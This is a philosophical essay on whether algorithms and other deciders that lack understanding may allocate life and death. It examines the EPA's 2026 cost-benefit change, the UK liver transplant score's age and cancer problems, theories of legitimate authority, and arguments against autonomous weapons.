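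Parfit ended with the slogan "Each counts for one. That is why more count for more." Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, argues that the second sentence doesn't follow from the first, and uses voting rules to show why. Under majority rule, it makes no difference which voters hold which preferences, so the rule treats them as equals. The same is true of a rule that requires unanimity, which gives each voter a veto. But under majority rule, a single changed vote can also break a tie. The philosophers Frances Kamm and T. M. Scanlon thought that equality required this, since if a second person joins one side of a tie and nothing changes, her life seems to have made no difference. Muñoz replies that under the unanimity rule an extra vote need not break a tie, yet no voter is worth less than another.

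Muñoz seems right that equality alone does not settle the matter. Scanlon was dissatisfied with his own treatment of it, and Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, quotes him as saying he was "under no illusion" that he had solved the problem. But there are other grounds for counting. *Don't Count on Taurek* argues that Taurek's position leads people to make inconsistent choices. One can also, like Parfit, simply find it more plausible that a second death makes things worse than that it does not.

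Taurek made an exception for public bodies. In his example, a Coast Guard captain with one ship must choose between many people stranded at the north end of a volcanic island and a few at the south. Taurek thinks the captain should probably sail north, but only because the islanders own the ship together and could have agreed on that policy beforehand. If nobody knew where they would be when the volcano erupted, a policy of saving the larger group would give each person the best chance of rescue.

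The residents who pay $100 each for cleaner air can reason in the same way. Each buys a lower risk for herself, and nobody has to claim that five deaths are worse than one. But Taurek also saw that the exception would not cover a few islanders who lived permanently in the south, because they would know that the policy gave them a worse chance than their neighbours. The family by the factory is in that position. To justify a rule that leaves the family exposed to protect more people elsewhere, a regulator has to say that more deaths are worse, as Parfit did, or find some other reason.

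Someone who only adds could therefore be missing a great deal or nothing. Parfit counts the five because each of them would lose everything, so he recognizes the loss to each person, as Taurek wanted, and then counts. A decider with only the numbers would choose five people over one for the same reason it would choose five vases over one. It would give the same answer as Parfit in the drug case, but it would have no reason to suspect that anything was wrong when comparing the two women's 10 and 7 QALYs.

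### What people feel when the numbers grow

Schelling doubted that people are at their best when they feel most, which challenges the view that understanding a life requires feeling what its loss would be. In *The Life You Save May Be Your Own* (1968), he imagines a six-year-old girl who needs an expensive operation to live until Christmas, and a post office swamped with small donations for her. He then imagines a report that, without a sales tax, hospitals in Massachusetts will get worse and a few more patients will die. He thought few people would cry or write a cheque in response to the report.

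Psychologists later tested whether people care more about identified victims than about statistical ones. A named child comes with a face and a story, and donors may be responding to those, so Small and Loewenstein (2003), in *Helping a victim or helping the victim*, tested the effect without providing either. In the laboratory, people were more willing to compensate someone who had lost money if that person had already been chosen than if the choice was about to be made, though they learned nothing about the person in either case. In a field study, people gave more towards a house for a needy family when the charity had already selected the family, again without learning who it was.

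In *Sympathy and callousness* (Small, Loewenstein and Slovic, 2007), participants were paid $5 to fill in a short survey and could then give some of the money to a charity. In one of the four experiments, those who read about Rokia, a seven-year-old girl in Mali, gave $2.38 on average, those who read statistics about hunger in Africa gave $1.14, and those who read both gave $1.43. The researchers also found that teaching people about this inconsistency made them give less to the identified victim without giving more to the statistical ones.

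These results have not held up well. Maier, Wong and Feldman (2024), in *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect*, repeated the work of Small and colleagues and found no support for the effect. They estimated its size at 0.000, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0 to 0.003, which leaves room for only a very small difference. Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated an experiment from Kogut and Ritov's *The "identified victim" effect* (2005) with 2,003 Americans. The original experiment found that identification mattered when there was a single victim, but in the replication people were no more willing to contribute to one identified victim than to one unidentified victim. People may still give generously to someone like Schelling's girl, but the laboratory evidence that they do so because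 she has a name and a face is now weak.

The psychologist Paul Slovic uses the term "psychic numbing" for the way feeling fails to grow, or even shrinks, as the number of victims rises. In 2014 Daniel Västfjäll, Slovic and colleagues reported experiments in which sympathy and donations were greatest for a single child and began to fall when there were two. The related single-victim result failed to replicate in a much larger sample, so the claim that compassion drops at two deserves caution. The weaker claim that feeling does not keep pace with the number of victims is more plausible, and is still enough to cause problems.

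The best-known figures come from a survey in the early 1990s, in which William Desvousges and colleagues asked people what they would pay to cover oil ponds where migrating waterfowl drowned. One group read that this would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and another 200,000. The average answers were $80, $78 and $88, so a hundredfold increase in the number of birds raised the average by a tenth.

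Critics pointed out that the questionnaire also gave the deaths as a share of the bird population, from much less than 1 per cent to about 2 per cent. Some respondents may have reasonably treated all of these shares as small, and others may have named a sum they thought suitable for a good cause. People also may not respond to human deaths in the same way as to bird deaths. Still, it is hard to believe that anyone grieves a hundred times more for 200,000 deaths than for 2,000.

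Nobody can experience 200,000 deaths as Orwell experienced the approach of one. A regulator can learn what one death is from an encounter like his, but must then multiply by the number of deaths. If it spent according to how strongly its officials felt, it would neglect the largest dangers. Having felt a loss is therefore a poor requirement for people who decide for large populations. It may help them see why a death matters at all, but that is different from helping them choose between two budgets.

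Psychic numbing also distorts the value of a statistical life when economists calculate it from surveys. Suppose residents say they would pay $100 to cut their risk of death by 1 in 100,000, and about the same to cut it by 5 in 100,000. The value of a statistical life is $10 million on the first answer and $2 million on the second. This is one reason to check surveys against the extra pay workers accept for dangerous jobs, although that method assumes that workers know the risks and have other jobs to choose from.

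### The Environmental Protection Agency in 2026

American agencies have put dollar values on deaths for decades, largely because presidents told them to compare costs and benefits. Ronald Reagan's 1981 order required the comparison for every economically significant regulation, and Bill Clinton's 1993 order, which still applies, told agencies to consider benefits they could not easily quantify as well as those they could (McCabe, 2026, *EPA's new way of evaluating pollution rules hands deregulators a sledgehammer*). The Daily Beast's *Trump Goon Issues Jaw-Dropping Insult to Value of Human Life* gives the EPA's figure as roughly $11.7 million a life. The Department of Transportation, which uses the method for road safety, set its figure at $13.2 million for 2023.

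In January 2026 the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, two of the deadliest common air pollutants. Joselow's *E.P.A. to Stop Considering Lives Saved by Limiting Air Pollution* (2026) reported the plan on 12 January, and the agency published it three days later in a rule on gas turbines. According to Mondaq's *Debate Erupts Over EPA Cost-Benefits Math* (2026), the agency argued that its earlier figures had suggested too much certainty. It would still state how much a rule reduced emissions while it looked for better methods.

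Lee Zeldin, who runs the EPA, wrote that the agency "will still be considering lives saved", as ABC News (2026) reported. Richard Revesz, an environmental lawyer interviewed for KIOS's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits of air pollution rules* (2026), replied that the costs to industry still have a dollar figure, so benefits without one are easier to ignore. The agency had earlier estimated that cleaning up fine particles was saving more than 230,000 lives a year. W. Kip Viscusi, an economist who helped to develop the method for pricing the risk of death, told Newsday that giving expected lives saved a value of zero was "unprecedented".

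Mondaq's article rightly notes in the agency's defence that the Clean Air Act largely requires the EPA to set its standards without weighing costs against the dollar value of better health. Dropping that value therefore does not change the law or remove existing limits. But the comparison still influences which rules an administration pursues and how it defends them.

The argument from uncertainty is weaker. Forecasts of a rule's cost to industry are uncertain too, as McCabe notes, and the agency still publishes them. Resources for the Future's *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits* calls the agency's reasons unsupported and out of step with established practice. If the agency doubted its figure of $11.7 million, it could have published a range. Even a very low value would have given those deaths some weight against the costs. Outside analysts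 still do the calculation. Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that repealing standards for cars and power plants will add about $780 billion in losses from dirtier air.

RAND had met this problem before. After the bombing study, one of its analysts, Edward Barlow, warned that factors analysts cannot yet quantify "tend to be omitted from serious consideration." The EPA's officials presumably understand what a death is as well as their predecessors did, but the old method would have required even an official who never thought about the dead to weigh $11.7 million per death against the cost of a filter.

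## The British formula for allocating donor livers

Transplant surgeons in the United Kingdom find out which patients die, unlike a regulator who weighs $11.7 million per death against the cost of a filter. Since March 2018, a formula has ranked named patients for many of the country's donor livers, and the patient at the top gets the first offer. The formula gives each patient a Transplant Benefit Score, which estimates how much longer that patient would live with a particular liver than without a transplant.

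Nobody claims that the formula understands what a life is, but people disagree about whether it is AI. In *Does the UK's liver transplant matching algorithm systematically exclude younger patients?*, Narayanan, Wang and colleagues call it AI because it comes from fitting a model to data and is too complex for doctors or patients to work through in their heads. A commenter on their essay replied that it is ordinary regression, and that calling it AI is "itself a kind of snake oil". The incapacity premise holds either way, so the case tests only the requirement premise.

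### How the score ranks patients

Under the earlier system, regions ranked patients by how severe their disease was. In 2013 NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, asked a working group to find the method that would lead to the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. Ranking by need gives priority to patients who would die soonest without a transplant, but some of them can be too ill to gain much from one. Ranking by utility favours those who would live longest after a transplant, even if they would have lived for years without it. A third method ranks patients by transplant benefit, the difference between their expected survival with the liver and without it. *The evolution of the liver transplant candidate* describes a simulation in which ranking by benefit reduced deaths on the list and produced the most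 years of life. The working group recommended this method in November 2014.

NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025) lists 16 inputs about the patient and six about the donor, somewhat fewer than earlier versions. The patient inputs include age, type of liver disease, several blood tests, previous abdominal surgery and, for patients with liver cancer, the size and number of tumours. The donor inputs include age, cause of death and diabetes. The patient's age is the only input that the Seattle committee also decided to consider.

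The formula uses Cox regression, a standard technique in medical statistics. It starts from a baseline curve, S₀(t), which gives the share of reference patients still alive after t years. Each input x has a coefficient b, and together they give the patient a multiplier:

r = exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

The patient's survival curve is then S₀(t) raised to the power r. If 80 per cent of reference patients survive two years, a patient with r = 2 has a 0.8² = 64 per cent chance of doing so. The area under the curve up to a given date is the number of years the patient can expect to live before that date. A computer calculates this area for life with the liver on offer and for life without a transplant, and the score is the first minus the second.

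Statisticians estimated the coefficients from the records of earlier patients, so nobody had to decide how much a tumour or ten years of age should count. People did decide that the formula should predict years of life, and that each year should count the same regardless of who lives it or how good their health is, unlike in a quality-adjusted life-year.

The computer repeats the calculation for every liver, and since the donor's details affect the result, a patient's rank can change from one liver to the next. It leaves out patients whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kilograms, and it applies rules about blood groups. The top-ranked patient's hospital has 45 minutes to answer the offer. If the surgeon declines, the next patient gets the offer. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, half of donors' livers needed no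 more than two such offers, but one was offered 18 times.

Many patients get a liver by a route other than the score. Those with sudden liver failure come before everyone on the scored list, as do some children with a rare cancer. When a donor has died because the heart stopped, rather than from brain death, the liver goes to a hospital, which chooses among its own patients. Patients whose disease makes their lives miserable but is unlikely to kill them soon, for example through constant itching, are ranked by waiting time on a separate list. For each liver that reaches this stage, the computer makes a random choice that gives the separate list a one-in-ten chance of receiving it, a lottery much like the names in a hat in Los Angeles. If patients' scores match to five decimal places, the one with the lower registration number comes first.

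### Five years or a lifetime

NHS Blood and Transplant's public description, *National Liver Offering Scheme*, says the scheme should increase the number of life-years gained from transplants. But both areas in the calculation stop at five years, so a patient who would live another forty years with a new liver can score no more for those years than one who would live another five. Narayanan and colleagues report that the developers chose five years because they had no data beyond that.

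Suppose that a liver suits two patients, one aged 28 and the other 62. The figures are invented.

| Patient | Horizon | Expected years with the liver | Expected years without | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 28 | Five years | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.7 |
| Aged 62 | Five years | 4.4 | 2.4 | 2.0 |
| Aged 28 | Lifetime | 36 | 6 | 30 |
| Aged 62 | Lifetime | 14 | 3 | 11 |

The older patient gets the liver if the horizon is five years, but the younger one gets it by a wide margin if the horizon is a lifetime. A statistician could use the survival curves to find the horizon in between at which their gains are equal, but the curves would not show whether the health service should choose a longer or shorter one.

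Testing can't settle which horizon to use without a measure of results. The lifetime horizon will do better if the measure is total years of life, and a short one will probably do better if the measure is deaths on the waiting list over the next few years. The working group's brief mentioned both deaths and length of survival, and in this example the two measures favour different patients.

There are reasonable arguments for a five-year horizon. Predictions for the next thirty years are partly guesswork because treatments will change. The older patient is also likely to die sooner, and if he gets this liver, the younger one may still be alive when another comes. He could add that each of them has only their remaining life to lose, and that under a lifetime horizon he would lose to almost anyone her age. But if older patients keep joining the list above her, the younger patient may become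 too ill for the operation before she is offered a liver. She could also argue that he has already had the thirty-four years she is asking for.

These are moral arguments about what each of them stands to lose, and reasonable people will weigh them differently. The developers seem to have chosen five years because of the length of their records rather than because of such arguments.

### Younger patients, cancer and the survival figures

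A patient group had raised the problem in 2015, three years before the scheme started. In comments that Narayanan and colleagues quote, it told the health service that the cap would understate how much younger patients gain, and that these patients had "not yet had the chance to live their lives". It also predicted that young adults would lose out because, unlike children, they would compete directly with everyone else.

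Narayanan and colleagues explain why the effect is so large. About 85 per cent of patients survive five years after a transplant, so most groups can expect to live about 4.5 of the next five years with a new liver. Because this figure hardly differs between patients, the score ranks them mostly by need, meaning how soon each would die without a transplant, even though it was designed to measure benefit. Younger patients are more likely to survive five years without a transplant, so they rank lower.

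In November 2023 the Financial Times published an investigation centred on Sarah Meredith, a 31-year-old with cystic fibrosis and other genetic conditions. As Narayanan and colleagues retell it, she learned of the score by accident, her liver doctors lacked even basic knowledge of it, and there was no way to appeal. When she asked the health service to explain it, she was repeatedly told she wouldn't understand. Palak Trivedi, a liver specialist in Birmingham, told the newspaper that patients under 45 could not score high enough for priority however ill they were.

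The health service denied that it was impossible for a young patient to reach the top. Over three financial years, 133 people aged 17 to 39 had received livers through the score, each as the patient in the country who would benefit most, and another 285 had received them by other routes. These figures refute the claim, but they don't show that the score treats young patients well. The scored list led to about 2,400 transplants in seven and a half years. If those three years were typical, people under 40 received very roughly one in seven of those transplants. Whether that is too few depends on how many people under 40 were waiting and how ill they were.

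Other evidence suggests that the formula does disadvantage younger patients. In 2023, agediscrimination.info reported that they waited on average 156 days longer than patients over 60. PSC Support, a charity for people with a disease of the bile ducts, published *NLOS Review* (2025) as a joint statement with six other patient organisations. It quotes a modelling study by Attia and others, who found that the formula predicted more benefit for older patients not ill enough to join the waiting list than for many younger patients with very severe disease. After 2018, however, death rates on the list became more even across age groups, which gives some support for sending more livers to older patients.

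The formula also misjudged patients with cancer. In a letter to The Lancet, *Implausible algorithm output in UK liver transplantation allocation scheme*, Attia, Rowe and Harrison (2023) pointed out that, for two patients alike in every other way, it predicted that the one with cancer would live longer without a transplant. Longer expected survival without a transplant lowers a patient's score, and patients with cancer rarely received livers through the formula in its first three years, excluding a suspension during the pandemic.

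Narayanan and colleagues trace the error to fitting separate models to patients with and without cancer. If the patients with cancer in the records had healthier livers, the models could describe each group correctly and still make a tumour look protective. They compare this with an earlier model that predicted that asthma lowered the risk from pneumonia. Patients with asthma had done better because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. Defenders of the liver score answered Attia and colleagues in The Lancet, arguing that patients with cancer often have more stable livers and can do badly after an early transplant because the cancer returns. Stutchfield, Attia and Rowe (2023) replied in *UK liver transplantation allocation algorithm*. The defenders' point may justify giving some of these patients lower priority, but it doesn't make it plausible that getting a tumour prolongs anyone's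 life.

Anyone with enough biological knowledge to know what a tumour does could have spotted this mistake, given a list of the formula's predictions for pairs of similar patients. Seeing the problem with the time horizon, however, required some understanding of what forty more years would mean to a 28-year-old.

The strongest evidence for the scheme is about survival. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* (Allen, Taylor and colleagues, 2024), whose authors include advisers to the scheme, reports that deaths on the waiting list fell in the scheme's first two years and that survival after transplants did not worsen. The longer record is less clear. NHS Blood and Transplant found that in the years before the scheme, 10 to 11 per cent of patients died or became too ill for a transplant within a year of joining the list. Since then the figure has varied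 between 6 and 12 per cent, over a period that includes the pandemic. One-year survival after a transplant has not changed significantly.

Even the early improvement may have had little to do with ranking patients by benefit. Narayanan and colleagues suspect that the new score simply measures need better than the old one did, or that sharing livers nationally helped patients in regions that had been short of them. A national list ranked by need alone might have saved as many patients.

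### Whether deciding better gives a right to decide

Suppose the scheme does save more lives than surgeons would if they allocated livers themselves. The philosopher Joseph Raz thought a fact like this could make an authority legitimate. On the service conception he set out in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), an authority serves people by helping them do what they already have reason to do. It has legitimate authority over someone if she is likely to act better on her own reasons by following its directives than by relying on her own judgment. For example, a walker on a foggy glacier has good reason to avoid the crevasses, and she will avoid more of them by following her guide's instructions.

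The test does not require understanding. A guide who could detect every crevasse would pass it even without knowing why falling into one is bad. If Raz is right, the requirement premise is false, at least where a decider without understanding gets people to act better.

The test applies naturally to surgeons. A surgeon in Leeds has reason to care about a dying patient in London, but she sees her own patients every day and may overrate their claims. If following the national ranking corrects for this, she should treat the ranking as binding even when her own judgement differs.

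Raz's test applies less naturally to patients. The score doesn't direct a 28-year-old patient to do anything, and giving the liver to somebody else doesn't help her act better on her own reasons. Arguably she has a duty not to take a liver to which another patient has a stronger claim, and the ranking helps her respect it, but the two patients disagree about whose claim is stronger. Whether the surgeon acts better by following the ranking likewise depends on whether she has more reason to prevent deaths over the next five years or to add the most years of life. Raz's test can't be applied to the score until somebody answers that moral question.

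Raz also held that a directive can have authority only if it is, or is at least presented as, somebody's view about what people ought to do. NHS Blood and Transplant has such a view and expresses it by adopting the regression equation, which has no view of its own. So on Raz's account, the authority would belong to the organisation, which uses the score to exercise it.

David Estlund, another philosopher, denies that deciding well gives someone the right to decide. In *Democratic Authority* (2008), he calls this inference the expert/boss fallacy. An expert may know better than everyone else what should be done, but the others can admit this and still ask what makes the expert their boss. Stone and Mittelstadt agree, and list Raz among the theorists who base legitimacy on results. They think people under someone else's power still have a moral complaint about it even when the results are good.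 Their example was the friend whose finances you could manage better than she does.

Raz has an answer to that example, because he accepted that on some matters it is more important for people to decide for themselves than to decide well. A person's own money is plausibly one of those matters. A donor liver is not, because none of the patients has a right to decide who gets it, and it goes to waste if nobody decides. When somebody has to decide for everyone, skill seems a much better qualification than it does with a friend's savings.

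But skill is still not enough to give someone the right to allocate livers. If a software firm broke into the health service's computers and replaced the score with one that saved more patients, surgeons who followed the new ranking would act better on their reasons. Yet few people would think the firm had the right to allocate livers. Anyone who thinks it lacks that right must accept part of Estlund's objection.

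Estlund argues that competence matters too, because if only fairness mattered, a society could decide its laws by tossing a coin. He thinks people should obey a democratic procedure because it tends to do better than chance, by standards that no reasonable point of view has grounds to reject. He compares it with a jury, whose verdict binds even people who think it mistaken. By that comparison, the score would need a respectable record and an acceptable procedure behind it. It has some record, but a reasonable 28-year-old could reject the standard by which that record counts as good.

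### Consent, shared reasons and a democratic mandate

Stone and Mittelstadt examine three ways people could gain power over others through an automated system without relying on its results. They add that an institution doesn't need a new mandate for every tool it buys, but may need one when the tool changes who decides or what they can do. The liver scheme changed both, since it moved much of the choice from hospitals to a national ranking designed by statisticians and doctors.

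Consent would be the simplest basis for legitimacy, but it must be informed, and people must have a reasonable alternative. Sarah Meredith could not have consented to a score she did not know existed. Better leaflets would have solved that, but she would still have had no other list to join, and a patient who must accept the ranking or die has no reasonable alternative. Stone and Mittelstadt conclude that consent can at best justify low-stakes systems.

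Public reason is John Rawls's idea that political power should rest on reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or philosophy. It would rule out favoring patients for their church activity, which impressed the surgeon on the Seattle committee, because an atheist doesn't have to accept that as a reason. But Rawls meant the idea for a constitution's essentials, and Stone and Mittelstadt argue that shared reasons are not enough to settle the details of a particular system. For example, everyone can accept that the health service should save lives and treat patients as equals, but reasonable people disagree about what this means for the horizon. Some think it means giving the young a chance to grow old, and others think it means ignoring age.

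This leaves democratic authorisation, which Stone and Mittelstadt favour. They start from the idea that power is objectionable when some people decide for others who have no equal say. Elections can give citizens roughly equal influence, provided they can control and replace their representatives. Citizens need not vote on technical matters. Parliaments, for instance, authorise insurance companies and forbid them to discriminate, but don't set each customer's premium. Because influence is never perfectly equal, Stone and Mittelstadt treat legitimacy as a matter of degree.

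The British scheme does fairly well by this standard, and it is much more accountable than the seven anonymous people in Seattle were. A public body runs it within a health service that answers to elected governments. Officials discuss the principles behind the policy with patient groups every year, and the British Liver Trust's *New system for allocating livers for transplant is now live* says the charity was represented on the advisory group that helped develop the algorithm.

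The weak point is the division between general principles, which elected bodies set, and technical details, which they leave to experts. The length of a follow-up period, though it looks like a technical detail, largely determined whether the scheme would favour older or younger adults, and nobody put that choice to the public. Narayanan and colleagues see a wider pattern, in which automated systems tend to maximise a total because totals are easy to calculate. No committee would want to decide how many points a patient should lose for drinking, and predicting survival seems to spare everybody such decisions. They object to maximising years of life only when it is adopted because it is convenient.

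*Should AI allocate livers for transplant?* (Drezga-Kleiminger, Demaree-Cotton and colleagues, 2023) reports that most participants in an online survey of the British public supported using AI to allocate livers, and that they cared more about accuracy, consistency and impartiality than about empathy. This is evidence that people would tolerate such a system, but it cannot settle whether the formula should count five years or a lifetime, because participants were approving of AI in general.

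Wider participation also takes time. Narayanan and colleagues cite the development of a kidney allocation formula in the United States, where the public took part and found flaws that the developers had missed. The process took ten years, and a far worse system stayed in use in the meantime. Patients who die during such a consultation also have grounds for complaint.

### Understanding held by the rule's makers

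Someone can accept the requirement premise without condemning the liver score, because the people who designed the score might supply the required understanding. Similarly, an executor can distribute a dead woman's property without understanding why she left the piano to her nephew, because she understood it when she wrote the will. On this view, the premise requires that someone involved understand what a life is, and it is enough if the people who wrote the rule and can revise it do.

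That seems right but incomplete. The woman knew her nephew, while the makers of the score were writing a rule for thousands of strangers, and their understanding could help those patients only if they knew how the rule would affect them. Several times they did not. *Updating the Estimates Used to Calculate the Estimated Transplant Benefit Score*, a 2021 paper by NHS Blood and Transplant staff, describes "unexpected results" when they tried to refit the formula to newer patients. They traced these to the choice of which year's registrations to use as the baseline. In September 2019 an untested change to the scheme affected how many patients appeared in the ranking, and it took eight days to remove. Every liver specialist involved knew that cancer kills, yet the score's problem with cancer lasted much longer than the 2019 error.

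The five-year cap is a different kind of failure, because the patient group did understand it. In 2015 the group explained what the cap would do to young adults and why that mattered, which is much of what moral understanding requires on Hills's account. But the group could not change the rule. The developers could, and according to Narayanan and colleagues, even the developers' 2024 paper on the scheme discussed the cap without mentioning that it lowers the priority of the young. Understanding the formula's effects helps patients only if the people who understand them can change the formula, or if those who can change it listen.

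Hills's account also includes the ability to explain, which was missing at the bedside. Meredith eventually got her answer from a web page built by Ewen Harrison, a surgeon who co-wrote the Lancet letter. Anyone can enter a patient's details there and see the score. She could see how changing the age affected it without knowing any statistics. The health service could have offered every patient a similar page.

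The formula's makers re-estimated it in October 2022, partly to correct how it treated cancer. In May 2023, after discussion in two committees, they set one coefficient to zero in the models for patients without cancer, so that being in hospital no longer affected those patients' scores. They made this decision, which the formula could not have made about itself, even though the data had shown a statistically significant effect.

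A full review followed. In March 2025, the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* invited patients to contribute. In a joint statement in April, PSC Support and the other charities asked the reviewers to publish the calculation in a form patients could follow, give more weight to years of life beyond the fifth, and take account of quality of life on the waiting list. One patient, who received a transplant at 27, described having planned to end their life if it got any worse. Counting such misery would raise a patient's priority, because a transplant improves life more when life without one is worse.

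The reviewers presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. The charity PSC Support responded to the finished review in *NLOS*, agreeing that the scheme had to change and endorsing the recommendations that address the disadvantage its patients face, including longer waits. NHS Blood and Transplant's *Medical Director Bulletin* then announced that Ian Rowe, who also co-wrote the Lancet letter, would lead the review's implementation with Lisa Mumford. The policy that took effect in October 2025 still included age, and it is unclear whether the revised scheme was in use a year later.

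To reduce the bias against younger patients, Narayanan and colleagues suggest collecting better data, or adjusting the formula until the ages of the people who get livers match what society thinks is right. They also mention removing age from the formula, which they dislike but think might be easier to defend to non-experts. Removing age would end the direct penalty for being young, but it would not give later years of life the extra weight the charities had asked for. If the horizon stayed at five years, the 28-year-old's thirty extra years would still count for no more than the 62-year-old's eleven. Choosing this remedy would therefore mean taking the moral view that a patient's age should neither help nor hurt. If their other details were the same, the two patients would get the same score, and the liver would go to the one with the lower registration number.

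## Autonomous weapons and acting for the right reasons

Few people would mind using a registration number to break a tie between two liver patients, even though the number is no reason to prefer either one. Some philosophers who write about war, however, think that whoever decides who lives and who dies must act for the right reasons. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser (2015) make the best-known version of this argument in *Autonomous Machines, Moral Judgment, and Acting for the Right Reasons*. They wrote about weapons, but the requirement they defend applies to "deciding matters of life and death", a phrase that Dombrovszki (2021) quotes in *The Unfounded Bias Against Autonomous Weapons Systems*. Taken literally, that includes allocating organs.

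An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a person approving each strike. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that whoever switches it on may not know which target it will hit, when or where. A drone whose pilot picks the targets by remote control is not autonomous in this sense. Purves and colleagues had in mind a weapon more capable than any then in service, including the Phalanx guns that defend warships. It would still be a narrow system, built only to fight.

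Governments have discussed these weapons at the United Nations for more than a decade without agreeing on a treaty. The latest talks, a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, ended in Geneva on 21 November 2026. According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), the conference gave a group of government experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. A month earlier, 163 states had voted in the General Assembly to call for negotiations. But decisions under the convention require consensus, and LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026), citing The Guardian, reports that Russia obstructed stricter limits and the United States did not support binding rules.

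Before the conference, Human Rights Watch warned of indiscriminate attacks, algorithmic bias and a loss of accountability in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026). A weapon that was accurate enough, and for which someone was accountable, might meet most of those concerns. Purves and colleagues wanted an objection that no technical improvement could remove, and they hoped it would not also apply to driverless cars.

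### Whether rules can capture moral judgement

Their first argument is about rules. *Should we stop killer robots?* (2015), a commentary on their paper, sets it out like this:

1. An autonomous weapon can exercise moral judgement only if moral judgement is codifiable, meaning that someone could reduce it to a complete list of principles.
2. Moral judgement is not codifiable.
3. Therefore an autonomous weapon cannot exercise moral judgement.

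Several moral philosophers accept step 2. John McDowell argued in 1979 that any moral code, however carefully written, would face cases in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong." Jonathan Dancy goes further and holds that moral judgement responds to each case without relying on general principles. Purves and colleagues add that even Brad Hooker, who thinks morality consists of rules, accepts that telling whether a rule applies can take sensitivity and imagination.

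They say much less in defence of step 1. Programmers have to give a computer step-by-step instructions, and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher and early critic of AI, doubted that any such instructions could reproduce the unspoken knowledge people use when they decide. *Should we stop killer robots?* replies that a machine could learn from a large set of examples. Programmers would write the rules for drawing statistical conclusions from those examples, and the machine would use them to arrive at moral principles that no programmer had written. The commentary also mentions copying a human brain in software, which would not require anyone to state a moral principle either.

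The reply works because "codifiable" can mean either that people could write down principles that settle every case, which McDowell denied, or that some computer program could give the right answers. A trained network runs on instructions for doing arithmetic, none of which need be a moral principle. So even if McDowell is right about principles, it doesn't follow that no program can judge well. Dreyfus's doubts apply more directly to programs, but he was writing about systems of formal rules.

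However, learning from examples does not guarantee good judgement. The liver formula came from patients' records, yet it made a tumour look protective. The reply shows only that the first argument has not ruled out a machine with moral judgement. Purves and colleagues claimed that if they were right, their conclusion would hold "in every possible world where there are minds and morality." That is a strong claim to base on disputed views of ethics and computers.

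A health service may not want moral judgement in every allocation decision. A patient can challenge a published rule more easily than a stranger's sense of what the situation calls for. As McDowell's argument implies, any fixed rule will probably work badly for some unusual patient, whether a computer or a clerk applies it. A service can accept this to treat patients predictably. If it is justified in doing so, not every decision about who gets an organ needs moral judgement, even if no rule can replace that judgement.

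### The sociopathic soldier and the racist soldier

The second argument is meant to apply even if a weapon could choose its targets as well as any person. *Should we stop killer robots?* distinguishes three kinds of mistake a soldier can make in battle. He can get the facts wrong, for instance by taking a farmer for a gunman. He can make a sound decision but carry it out badly, perhaps by firing too late. Or he can make a moral mistake about whom he may attack. Purves and colleagues concede that machines may make fewer mistakes of fact and execution. In the commentary's example, a human soldier with sound moral judgement attacks the wrong target 20 per cent of the time, and a machine with no moral judgement does so 5 per cent of the time. Over a hundred attacks, using the soldier instead of the machine would mean fifteen more wrong targets.

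They answer that good results are not all that matters. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Whoever decides matters of life and death in war ought to act for the right reasons.
2. Acting for a reason takes certain mental states. On one view these are a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it, and on another they include an attitude of taking something to count in favour of the act.
3. Autonomous weapons have no such states.
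4. Therefore they cannot act for the right reasons, and this counts against using them however well they choose.

Step 3 depends on what kind of mind a machine could have. Step 1 draws on just war theory, which concerns when and how a war may be fought. The theory has long required a state to go to war with the right intention, and Augustine and Aquinas also cared about the state of mind in which soldiers fought. But Dombrovszki points out that applying the requirement to every act of every soldier goes beyond the traditional theory, so the case for this broader requirement depends heavily on the examples that Purves and colleagues give.

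In one example, a sociopath joins the army of a country that is defending itself against invasion. He takes no pleasure in hurting people, but he never sees harm to them as a reason against doing something. He likes following orders and kills many enemy soldiers. He never attacks civilians or uses excessive force, though his reasons are not moral. In another example, a racist who has long wanted to kill members of a certain ethnic group gets his chance when a country populated mostly by that group invades his own. He also keeps to the rules. Purves and colleagues expect readers to be troubled by sending either man to fight, and they think anyone who objects to deploying the sociopath should also object to deploying an autonomous weapon.

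The example of the racist soldier only weakly supports that conclusion. His hatred is the problem, and a weapon that cannot act for reasons cannot act from hatred. Two of the three philosophers later acknowledged this. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, Skerker, Purves and Jenkins write that the objection "cuts both ways", and that if most soldiers killed from evil motives, a concern about motives would favour replacing them with machines. *Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill?* (2022) goes further, arguing that a weapon that cannot act for the wrong reason is preferable to ordinary troops, who will probably act for the right one but might not. On that view, a concern about reasons favours human soldiers only if they are ideal, and even then sparing human lives might be a reason to send the machine.

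The sociopath is a better match, since he lacks moral reasons rather than having bad ones. But it is hard to believe that he will always keep to the rules, even in a thought experiment that stipulates it. Other people's pain gives him no reason to hold his fire when nobody is watching, so much of the unease about him may be a sensible fear of what he will do next. He also falls short of what people expect of a human being. Nobody thinks less of a guide dog for having no moral views about its owner's safety, and blind people trust such dogs with their lives.

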